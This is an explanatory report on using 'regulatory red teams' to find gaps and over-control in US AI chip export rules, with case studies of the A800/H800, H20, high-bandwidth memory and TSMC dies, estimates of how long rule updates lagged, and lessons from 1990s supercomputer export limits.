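# Regulatory red teams for AI chip export controls: testing rules against new hardware and shortening the delay in updating them

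## What AI chip export controls restrict and what a regulatory red team does

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send specified goods, software or technology abroad. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, chiefly to limit what China can buy. They are administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules describe chips by measurable properties such as processing speed. Chip designers can change those properties faster than an agency can change a rule, so a rule that initially restricted the right products may later miss products it should restrict, or restrict products it was not meant to. A regulatory red team is a technical team with a mandate to find such failures in draft or existing rules and report them to the people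 who can change the rules.

### Why governments control AI chips, and who writes the rules

The official case for the controls is largely military. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the audit agency of the US Congress, reports BIS's concern that China could use advanced chips to modernize its forces, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. A broader aim is to increase the US lead in technology. US policy had long been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, but in September 2022 the National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large a lead as possible". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from a Washington think tank, presents this as the reasoning behind the chip rules issued the following month. The two aims can require different rules. A chip that helps a Chinese company sell a better chatbot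 may do little for any weapon but still narrow the US lead, so anyone testing whether a rule works has to know which aim it is meant to serve.

BIS normally drafts the rules. According to GAO, the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury review the drafts, and Energy Department specialists have provided technical help on chips. But when BIS (2026) announced a rule in November on remote access (using chips in a data center over a network without owning or importing them), its press release credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

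The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority and lets it put a rule into force without first publishing a draft for comment. BIS issued its three main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as interim final rules, which can take effect before the public comment period ends, partly to keep buyers from stockpiling. As a result, outsiders who might have spotted a mistake first see the text when it already binds them, and companies complained to GAO about this. Company comments are also probably biased, because a company has good reason to report that a rule catches its harmless product but little reason to report a gap that leaves its other products unrestricted. GAO sorted the difficulties industry described in 145 public comments and a handful of interviews into ten categories, and none of them is a gap of that kind. This is weak evidence, though, because GAO had asked about trouble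 with compliance.

### How an item comes to need a license

In its basic guidance, BIS (2020) sets out four questions that an exporter has to answer. The first is what the item is. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code and a technical description, and the most advanced AI chips fall under the code 3A090. The second is where the item is going, and the exporter compares the code with a chart of countries. The third is who will receive it, because the government publishes lists of companies and people to whom exports require a license or are prohibited. The fourth is what the recipient will do with it, because some end uses require a license even for goods that are not on the control list.

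The exporter, not BIS, answers these questions. If a chip falls outside the list entry and nothing about the buyer or the use raises a problem, the company ships it without asking anyone. No official checks whether the chip defeats the purpose of the control, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the rule's wording. GAO found that companies had redesigned chips to perform slightly below the limits, and CSIS gives Nvidia's H800 as an example. Such a product is called a design-around. It lawfully falls just outside a threshold (the numerical limit above which an item needs a license) and keeps much of the capability that the rule was meant to restrict. In October 2023, BIS gained some visibility into exports through a procedure under which exporters of certain chips notify it and wait up to 25 days for an answer. It had received 66 such applications by the time of GAO's review.

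When an export needs a license, BIS decides on the application together with Defense, Energy and State, and must reach a decision or refer the matter to the President within 90 days. Under a "presumption of denial," the applicant must overcome a default refusal, while case-by-case review has no such default. A rule published on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026) moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must stay under limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth, an independent US laboratory must confirm its performance, and the exporter must meet several supply and security conditions. Thresholds can therefore determine both whether an exporter needs a license and how hard it is to get.

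The remote-access rule, in force since November 19, 2026, combines several of the four questions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send covered chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

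### What the rules try to measure

An AI chip's processing speed is the number of multiplications and additions it performs per second. Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip, performs 989 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025). The US measure of speed, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies this rate, in trillions, by the bit length, giving the H100 a score of roughly 15,800.

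The chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can move data to and from its memory. CSIS compares the processor to a fast assembly-line worker who stands idle whenever parts arrive late. Using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack beside the processor, is like replacing a warehouse across town with an automated one attached to the factory. CSIS gives bandwidths of 25 gigabytes a second for ordinary memory and 3,350 for HBM.

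Links between chips carry data between them so that many chips can work on one job. The remaining quantity is the number of chips in a cluster, which can't be determined from a single chip's specification. The remote-access rule addresses this by capping total computing power at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

Training and inference use these parts differently. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights. Processing speed matters because the chips can process much of this data in parallel. Thousands of chips must also repeatedly combine their adjustments, so training depends on the links between them.

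Inference, or running a trained model to produce outputs, has two phases. First, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and uses each weight it fetches many times, so processing speed usually limits how fast this phase runs. The chip then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it has to load the weights again for every token, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

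By a rough calculation, an H100 writing for a single user leaves more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity unused. The chip can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so writing needs only one operation per byte. Operators improve on this by serving many users together, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. But each conversation keeps its own store of intermediate results, and fetching these results stays limited by memory bandwidth however many users share the chip. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that the Chinese model Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times more data per operation when writing than when reading.

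Some newer model designs make the reading phase depend on memory as well, and CSIS argues that memory also limits training. Even so, a limit on processing speed alone mainly restricts training and reading prompts, and has much less effect on writing answers. That weakness has grown with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) observes that these models spend a larger share of their time in the writing phase.

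### What the team does with a rule

A regulatory red team starts with the text of a rule, a statement of its purpose, and technical facts about the products or services it covers. It then looks for gaps, which are cases that comply with the text but defeat the rule's purpose, and for over-control, where the text catches harmless cases. It reports its findings in order of importance, with a proposed fix for each.

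A hypothetical rule illustrates both errors. Suppose the rule requires a license for any chip that performs more than 1,000 trillion operations per second, and its stated purpose is to keep a foreign military from running large AI models at scale. Two hypothetical products then come to market.

| | Chip A, for data centers | Chip B, for hospital scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 950 trillion | 1,050 trillion |
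| Memory | 120 gigabytes | 24 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 gigabytes a second | 600 gigabytes a second |
| Links to other chips | Yes | None |
| Needs a license | No | Yes |

A chip running a model with 100 gigabytes of weights must read all of them to generate each token, so Chip A can generate up to 48 tokens a second for one user. Chip B doesn't have enough memory to hold the model, and several of them can't share it because they have no links. Even with more memory, Chip B would generate only six tokens a second. The rule allows exports of Chip A and blocks exports of Chip B, although Chip A is far better at the work the rule is meant to prevent.

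The team might rank Chip A first, because a manufacturer could sell it in large numbers, and propose a second limit, on memory bandwidth. For Chip B, it might propose an exemption for chips with little memory and no links. It would then check these proposals for loopholes. For example, a manufacturer might claim the exemption by selling chips with the links switched off, which the buyer could later switch on. CSIS describes a similar weakness in the 2022 rule, under which manufacturers could market chips with "configurable" link speeds and adjust them after the sale. The exemption should therefore require that the chips have no link hardware.

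Whether Chip A is a gap in the rule depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule aimed only to prevent the training of large models, the team would have to ask how fast Chip A's links are, and if they were slow, the chip might not be a gap. The team therefore needs the purpose as an input, because without it the team can find chips just below a limit but cannot tell which of them matter.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) provide the closest scholarly model in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They examined the European Union's AI Act for "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They counted a case only if it complied with the letter of the law, ran against its intent and made economic sense for the firm. The economic condition is also useful for chips because it excludes designs that nobody would build. They looked for weaknesses in the law's scope, its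 exemptions and the categories that decide how strictly it applies. As a historical example of a weakness in scope, they describe how seed producers responded when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops. The producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that fell outside the definition. Chip rules have the same kinds of openings in their thresholds, their license exceptions and the line between presumption of denial and case-by-case review.

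Yew and colleagues looked for ways around a law, but a red team for chip controls also has to find rules that do harm by restricting too much. A team credited only for finding gaps will tend to recommend ever lower limits, since a rule that controls everything has no gaps. Companies told GAO that the chip rules covered more technology than national security required, and BIS had to clarify that it had never intended the 2022 rule to cover telecommunications equipment such as internet routers.

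### Where the idea comes from

Armed forces rehearsed against simulated enemies long before the term "red team" existed. The "red" comes from American exercises of the 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Intelligence services adopted a related practice after surprise attacks. Israel's military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and the CIA set up its Red Cell after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) used the term for all such groups, whether they play the enemy, argue the opposite case or give independent advice. It defined them as groups that an organization sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions.

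Of the military programs the Board reviewed, the most similar to a red team for chip rules is a US Navy program started in the early 1970s to find weaknesses in US missile submarines. Its staff used physical principles to work out what was technically feasible for an opponent. A team testing a chip rule can likewise work out what a competent designer could build, without waiting for the product to go on sale.

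A missile defense program is a less encouraging precedent. Small groups of young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees and no classified information designed countermeasures to US defenses. They often built them with commercial electronics and standard tools, and in several cases saw them work in flight tests. After more than a dozen such projects, the Board could not tell whether they had much impact on the program. This is why a regulatory red team must report to people who can change the rule.

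The practice has since spread to civilian government. The UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook* page recommends that all departments use a Ministry of Defence guide. In the Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, David Bray proposes a standing team to examine draft US technology policies, including export controls.

### How the team differs from its neighbors

Rule drafters know a rule's purpose best, but they share the assumptions behind it. License officers apply the existing rule to particular exports. Outside the notification procedure, they see only exports that need a license, so they never see a chip that was successfully designed to avoid that requirement. Investigators look for violations of the law, so they handle smuggling, one of the weaknesses that CSIS describes. The red team handles two more, technical blind spots and lawful workarounds, though it may also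 report that a rule is impossible to enforce.

Industry advisory committees come closer to being red teams. BIS consulted its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, whose members come from companies and government, before it issued the main chip rules. One industry official has called for the revival of a second committee, attached to the President's Export Council, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Company engineers often know a chip better than any official does, and a red team should question them. But their employers sell the chips, so the engineers are better placed to supply facts than to rank the findings.

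The team also does not audit whether officials followed procedure. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) repeats earlier writers' warning that people share less about possible weaknesses when they mistake a red team for an audit. That warning applies to a regulatory red team because it depends on drafters speaking frankly.

A regulatory red team tests the text of a rule and may never examine an AI model. It is most likely to be confused with AI red-teaming, in which testers provoke a model into harmful or incorrect responses. A 2023 presidential order, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as structured testing for flaws in an AI system, but the term's meaning remains "fuzzy", according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). "Regulatory red team" is not an established legal term, and a government that created one might well call it something else.

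## Measuring the delay between a technical change and an updated rule

Implementation lag is the time between a technical change that weakens a rule and the day an updated rule takes effect. How much a red team could shorten it depends on which part of the process is slow. A good technical team could save most of a year if officials would otherwise need that long to notice what a new chip can do, but it may save very little if they already notice within weeks and then spend a year deciding how to respond.

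### The stages of the lag

The clock starts when the technical change occurs, and six things then have to happen:

1. Someone in government notices the change.
2. Analysts work out how it affects the rule's purpose.
3. The agencies with a say agree on a response.
4. BIS drafts the new rule.
5. BIS publishes it.
6. The rule takes effect.

These stages overlap. GAO reports that the National Security Council gave BIS information for the first chip rule in January 2022, and that BIS began developing the rule that spring and released it on October 7. The Office of Management and Budget asked other departments to review the draft, so agencies were still agreeing on the response after drafting had begun. The nine months from January to October are a rough baseline for agreement and drafting combined.

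Only the first and last stages of the process have firm public dates, because companies announce their products and each published rule includes its effective date. Dates for the middle stages come from leaks, congressional testimony and unnamed officials, and can easily be wrong by a month or more. An agency that wanted to measure its own delay would have to record these dates as each stage happened.

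### From lag to exposure

A simple formula turns the lag into a quantity of goods:

exposure = (shipments per month × months of lag) + goods bought early

Suppose a company ships 10,000 chips a month that a rule was meant to restrict, and updating the rule takes eight months. Customers who expect the update also buy 15,000 chips earlier than they otherwise would have, on top of normal monthly sales. The exposure is 95,000 chips, made up of 80,000 from eight months of normal sales and the 15,000 bought early.

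Shortening any stage of the delay by a month has the same effect on ordinary shipments, because it ends them a month sooner. When sales are growing, the months saved are also the busiest ones. Early buying starts only once customers expect a rule, so it depends mostly on the time between a leak or announcement and the effective date. Shortening that period reduces both early buying and ordinary shipments.

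Exposure probably overstates what a faster rule would have prevented. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips while Chinese companies could legally buy versions that were nearly as good. By early 2024, after those sales had ended, there were large smuggling operations. If a faster rule had ended the sales earlier, some customers would presumably have turned to smugglers sooner.

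### Four episodes

The table applies the stages to four gaps in the US chip rules. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips for other firms. A die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's processing, and the manufacturer later packages it with memory. The last two rows are judgments based on uneven evidence.

| | A800 and H800 | H20 | High-bandwidth memory | TSMC dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
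| Gap opens | October 7, 2022, with the first rule | February 2024, with the first shipments | October 7, 2022, when the first rule left memory out | By October 7, 2022 |
| Earliest dated sign that someone had noticed | December 2022, inside government | November 9, 2023, in public | June 11, 2024, in the press | October 2024, in the press |
| New requirement announced | October 17, 2023 | April 9, 2025 | December 2, 2024 | January 15, 2025 |
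| In force | October 23, 2023, for Nvidia's fastest data center chips | April 9, 2025 | December 31, 2024 | Early 2025 |
| Total lag | 12½ months | 14 months | Up to 27 months | Up to 27 months or more |
| Longest stage | Agreement and drafting | Agreement | Agreement, among the stages with dates | Probably noticing |
| Main kind of delay | Administrative | Technical, then a policy choice | Administrative | Technical |

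### The A800 and H800, worked through

The A800 and H800 were versions of Nvidia's A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, which kept them outside the 2022 rule. Officials left this gap because they misjudged how quickly Nvidia could develop a compliant chip. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected this to take several years. But Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. It blew some of these fuses on A100s it had already manufactured, which slowed their links and turned them into A800s.

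Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. That date comes from unnamed people speaking to one analyst, Gregory Allen, but if it is right, the government took less than three months to notice and analyze the problem and another ten to respond. No public account shows how much of those ten months went to reaching agreement and how much to drafting. Besides closing this gap, BIS's 2023 rules extended the controls to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, and answered public comments on the 2022 rule. The delay therefore looks mainly administrative, although waiting to fix the gap as part of a larger package was also a choice.

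The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that advocates tighter controls, says the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months, counting from its announcement in March 2023. That count is fair for the H800, but it understates how long the rule had a gap because it leaves out the A800, which Nvidia had been shipping since October 2022.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, is a second source for the number of chips. It estimates sales from Nvidia's reported revenue and chip prices. The figures below are in thousands.

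| Quarter | A800 | H800 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | 28.1 | 0 | 28.1 |
| January to March 2023 | 29.3 | 7.4 | 36.6 |
| April to June 2023 | 26.2 | 32.3 | 58.5 |
| July to September 2023 | 28.4 | 56.8 | 85.2 |
| October 2023, until the ban | 9.1 | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| Total | 121.1 | 116.4 | 237.5 |

Nvidia sold an average of 19,000 of these chips a month over twelve and a half months. About 88 percent of them shipped after the end of December 2022, when officials reportedly already knew about the gap. If the new rule had taken effect at the end of June 2023, it would have stopped about 114,000 chips. Shortening the delay by 30 percent would therefore have stopped 48 percent of the sales, because sales had risen to 28,000 chips a month by the third quarter.

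By the same arithmetic, if a red team had spotted the A800 on the day the rule came out and every later step had taken as long as it did, the fix would have come about two months sooner and stopped roughly 57,000 chips. A review before release could have avoided the whole exposure, but only if someone had asked how quickly Nvidia could modify a finished chip and the drafters had acted on the answer.

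These estimates are rough, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that most of its ranges run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. If every quarter's error were in the same direction, the total could be anywhere from 187,000 to 302,000 chips. At Epoch AI's prices, the central estimate comes to about $5 billion. This is compatible with the more than $9 billion in sales to China that Nvidia disclosed for roughly the same period, which included other products. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, and the estimated H800s alone would fill about 57 clusters of that size.

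The figures can't separate any rush of early buying in October 2023 from ordinary sales, because Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each of Nvidia's financial quarters. BIS had given companies a reason to rush by announcing the rule on October 17 but setting November 17 as its effective date. Fortune (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. But on October 23, the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its fastest data center chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). At the third quarter's pace, Nvidia would have sold another 23,000 chips in the 25 days removed from the waiting period, not counting any orders it brought forward.

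### The H20 and the growing role of inference

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, combined a slow processor with fast memory, so the October 2023 limits did not cover it. People outside government noticed almost at once. IFP's notes cite a November 9, 2023 article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose title called the H20 faster than the H100. The article appeared eight days before the limits were originally due to take effect and about three months before the first H20s shipped.

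The government didn't require a license for the H20 until 17 months later, and the reason for the delay seems to have changed during that time. At first, the chip's importance was an open technical question. In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that customers used 40 percent of its chips' capacity for inference, up from about 10 percent in 2016. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, then strengthened the case for controlling inference chips.

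This technical change has no single date, and the measured lag depends heavily on which date is used. It was 14 months counting from the first H20 shipments, seven months from o1 and eleven weeks from R1. IFP argues for an early date, saying that AI researchers could see the importance of chips like the H20 almost a year before April 2025. That claim is hard to check, and IFP is an advocate that wrote after R1, with hindsight.

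By the spring of 2025 the remaining obstacle was probably political. IFP pointed to reports that a regulation covering the H20 might be ready to issue, and cited an April 9 NPR article whose headline reported that the administration had backed off after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. But that same day the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two, and that the government extended it indefinitely on April 14. If the press reports were right, the administration chose the last part of the delay and then reversed itself. Faster technical work would probably not have changed that.

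Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024 and 362,000 in the first quarter of 2025, an exposure of 1.3 million chips, or roughly 95,000 a month. The 2024 estimate is close to the one million that Reuters attributed to analysts, which Epoch AI quotes in its methodology.

IFP also gives a figure of 1.3 million, but this is its estimate of the H20s that three Chinese companies had on order when it wrote. IFP divided a press report of at least $16 billion in orders by an assumed price of $12,000 per chip. Epoch AI's price range for 2025, $10,000 to $13,000, would give between 1.2 and 1.6 million chips, so the estimate is reasonable if the press report was. Still, Nvidia could not have delivered the order all at once. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on April 27, and at that pace $16 billion of chips would take about ten months to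 ship. IFP's number is therefore better read as the chips that could ship over most of the following year.

It is also unclear how much of the order was early buying. Reuters linked a jump in H20 orders that February to Chinese companies' adoption of DeepSeek's models, but buyers also had reason to expect a ban. In a case like this, an analyst can estimate the total exposure but cannot divide it between the formula's two terms.

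Exposure is also hard to measure because the total depends on how chips are converted into a common unit. Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents by processing speed, which makes an H20 worth about 0.15 of an H100 and the whole exposure worth about 200,000 H100s. IFP, following SemiAnalysis, rates the H20 as 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, which would make the same chips worth 1.6 million H100s, eight times as many. An analyst has to know whether the rule is meant to restrict training or inference before calculating a total.

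The delay also raised the cost of acting. When BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in October 2023, Nvidia (2023) told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong. The H20 was made for one market, and when it was restricted after 14 months of sales, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

The policy then changed. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, the government later approved H20 exports only in limited quantities. But in December 2025 Nvidia hoped to send China 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia hopes to ship first H200 GPUs to China by February* (2025), and in January BIS eased the licensing policy for that chip. The H200 is an H100 with more memory and is far more powerful than the H20. Anyone keeping a record of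 implementation lag should record a decision like this as a policy change. Counting the months after it as delay would blame the rulemaking process for a policy that the government had adopted openly.

### High-bandwidth memory and buying ahead of a rule

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, depended on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea for its processors. The US rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted finished AI chips but not HBM sold separately. About 20 months passed between the first rule and the first press report of a planned control on HBM, and no public record shows when during that period officials recognized the gap.

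Accounts differ on when the plan leaked. IFP cites a Bloomberg article of June 11, 2024, nearly six months before the rule. Allen gave the date as July in his testimony to Congress and August in his CSIS report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on December 2, but exporters did not have to comply with its HBM provisions until December 31. Buyers therefore had between four and almost seven months' warning. BIS issued the rule in interim final form, which it uses partly to prevent stockpiling, but still gave exporters another 29 days.

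Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a full year of production. In his testimony a month later, Allen called it a "multi-year stockpile", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*. IFP cites Allen's report for its figure of a year, so that figure is not independent confirmation.

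Even the lower figure implies that early buying mattered more than ordinary sales. If Huawei built up the whole stock in the six months after the leak while continuing to use HBM at its normal rate, it would have bought eighteen months' supply in six months. Early buying would then make up two-thirds of the exposure after the leak, or less if Huawei had started earlier.

Allen blames disagreement among agencies. He told Congress that some officials want a surprise attack, others want no attack, and they compromise on an "attack without the surprise". On his account, reaching agreement was the longest stage with known dates, and the delay was mainly administrative. In the agencies' defense, an effective control had to reach foreign products, because two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, held 91 percent of the HBM market in 2023. Allen acknowledged that negotiating with allies takes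 time, and that acting without them could lead them to replace American parts. It is not known whether such talks delayed the HBM rule.

Secrecy would not have removed the problem entirely, because companies also stockpile against rules that nobody has yet proposed. *DeepSeek*, Allen's written testimony, describes two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, that bought more manufacturing equipment than they had customers for. One source called the strategy "buy everything you can, while you can". The companies later sold the unused machines to SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. After that sale, SMIC expected to raise its output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, to 50,000 a month by the end of 2025. CSIS had estimated its output at about 20,000 a month.

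A red team also creates a risk, because its reports describe which products escape a rule and how the government might restrict them. If a report leaked, buyers would know exactly what to stockpile.

### TSMC dies that reached Huawei

The last episode outright violated the rules. TSMC was not supposed to make advanced AI chips for Huawei, but other firms placed the orders on Huawei's behalf. The weak point was that manufacturers had to rely largely on what customers said about their own designs. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that manufacturers found it very hard to detect false descriptions of a chip's performance.

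Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei, while SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and CSIS's industry sources said that about three-quarters of the units survived packaging. Two million dies would yield about 750,000 working chips. These are equivalent to about 575,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, nearly four times the A800s and H800s combined.

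The diversion became public in October 2024, when news outlets reported that the research firm TechInsights had found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and that TSMC had notified the Commerce Department. If officials learned of the problem only around then, about two years after the first chip rule, noticing it was probably the longest stage, since the new rule followed within three months. The shipments were already illegal, so officials could have acted against them without a new rule if they had known. The delay was technical in that the government and the manufacturers lacked the information to tell a forbidden design from a permitted one.

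The foundry due diligence rule, which the Commerce Department announced on January 15, 2025, is meant to supply that information. It covers processors made with 16/14-nanometer or more advanced manufacturing methods. To export one without a license, a manufacturer now needs a designer or packaging company that meets BIS's requirements to attest to the processor's performance. But CSIS points out that the rule also covers chips unrelated to AI, and that a harmless chip can be refused export if no reliable party will attest to its performance.

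The new rule could not recover the dies Huawei already had. SemiAnalysis describes them as a "die bank" that Huawei could draw on while SMIC, its domestic supplier, was still struggling to increase production. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, up from 507,000 the year before, using dies from both manufacturers.

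## How earlier rules on computers and synthetic drugs were kept up to date

Governments tried to control other fast-changing products by technical definition before chips. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the US limited exports of high-performance computers, but commercial progress kept making the restricted machines common. Chemists got around drug laws by altering banned substances to make legal ones. Officials in both fields tried several ways of keeping the rules up to date, and the records show roughly how long each took.

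### How the computer limits rose

From 1984 the United States and Japan coordinated their exports of about ten named supercomputers. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart for the Commerce and Defense Departments. The formula, called composite theoretical performance, combined the speed of a computer's processors with the length of the numbers they handled and, to a lesser extent, the machine's internal bandwidth. This let officials compare computers of any design by a single number.

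*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces most of the later changes. The dates below are when each change was announced or the rule was published, and some changes took effect later.

| Date | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputer definition agreed with Japan |
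| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in those countries (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in those countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All buyers in those countries |
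| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All buyers in those countries |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | All buyers in those countries, under a new measure |

The limit for civilian buyers in China stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years and then rose 27-fold in 30 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a license under the 1996 limit.

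With so many changes, officials lost track of some of the numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which revised the rules, noted that a provision on license processing still used a level of 500 MTOPS from the mid-1990s, which earlier updates had "repeatedly overlooked". A red team can catch this kind of mistake with little effort by searching the regulations for every place a number appears.

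### The waiting period

Congress slowed some of the changes in November 1997. It acted after learning that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons facilities had obtained American supercomputers, according to the chairman's opening statement in the U.S. Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). The new law required the President to justify to Congress any increase in the limits for countries such as China. Exporters also had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, and officials then had ten days to object.

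The President could raise this notification level, but the increase took effect only six months after the report to Congress. Increases in the license limit could take effect immediately. In August 2000 the license limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS at once, but the notification level could not rise until February 2001, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The previous increase in the notification level had taken effect on August 14, only 16 days before the President announced its replacement. By 2006 the waiting period for raising the notification level was 60 days.

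This delay held up decisions to loosen controls, so its main effect was extra paperwork for machines that the government no longer thought worth licensing. The chip episodes since 2022 mostly involved delays in tightening controls. If the law treated loosening and tightening separately, Congress could make officials wait before loosening a chip limit without also delaying them in closing gaps.

### The Stanford method

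Goodman and colleagues reasoned that computer controls made sense only if important military problems required powerful computers, hostile countries were capable of working on those problems, and governments could control the machines. They used these three premises to derive a range within which a limit could work.

The lower bound of the range was the performance of the best computer that a country of concern could get despite the controls, whether it built the machine itself or bought one that governments could no longer track. Computers are hard to track when they are small, cheap and easy to upgrade, and when many dealers sell them in large numbers. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after its launch. It therefore put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end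 of the decade.

Military applications determined the top of the range. The researchers asked the people who ran these applications for the least powerful machine that could do each job usefully, and looked up its MTOPS rating. One group of research and design jobs needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which included weather forecasting for military operations and battlefield surveillance, needed at least about 10,000. A limit just under 7,000 would lift controls on the machines whose export nobody could control, and still withhold the computing power that both groups needed. The government set the limit at 7,000 for civilian buyers.

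Because both ends of the range move, Goodman and colleagues recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year. Their method would show that no workable limit existed once uncontrollable machines could do every job that mattered. They repeated the analysis in 1998, with Patrick Homer in place of Burkhart, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, and concluded that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past".

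### What GAO criticized

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the first Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its central claim, that computers of a certain power were uncontrollable. The study's criteria were also vague. For example, tracking could become difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand machines. The researchers were assigned to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers but did not, because, the lead author said, the government did not collect the necessary data. The administration then raised the limits without a threat assessment of its own. Officials could not explain why they chose 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when the study considered anything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

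GAO had looked for foreign computers that rivaled American ones and found few available to countries such as China. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the Senate that this was the wrong question, because the chips needed to build such computers were available everywhere. He added that the Stanford researchers had confidential company data they could not publish. He acknowledged that officials had asked what they could control before they considered national security. He thought the opposite order was futile, because an ordinary personal computer was enough to design a nuclear weapon and nobody could stop the sale of personal computers.

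Reinsch was probably right about the order, and the study's forecast was fairly accurate. GAO reported that the industry expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. But outsiders could not check the reasoning behind the limits. A red team that relies on companies' confidential data will have the same problem unless it records the reason for each number and lets a reviewer with access to the data check that reasoning.

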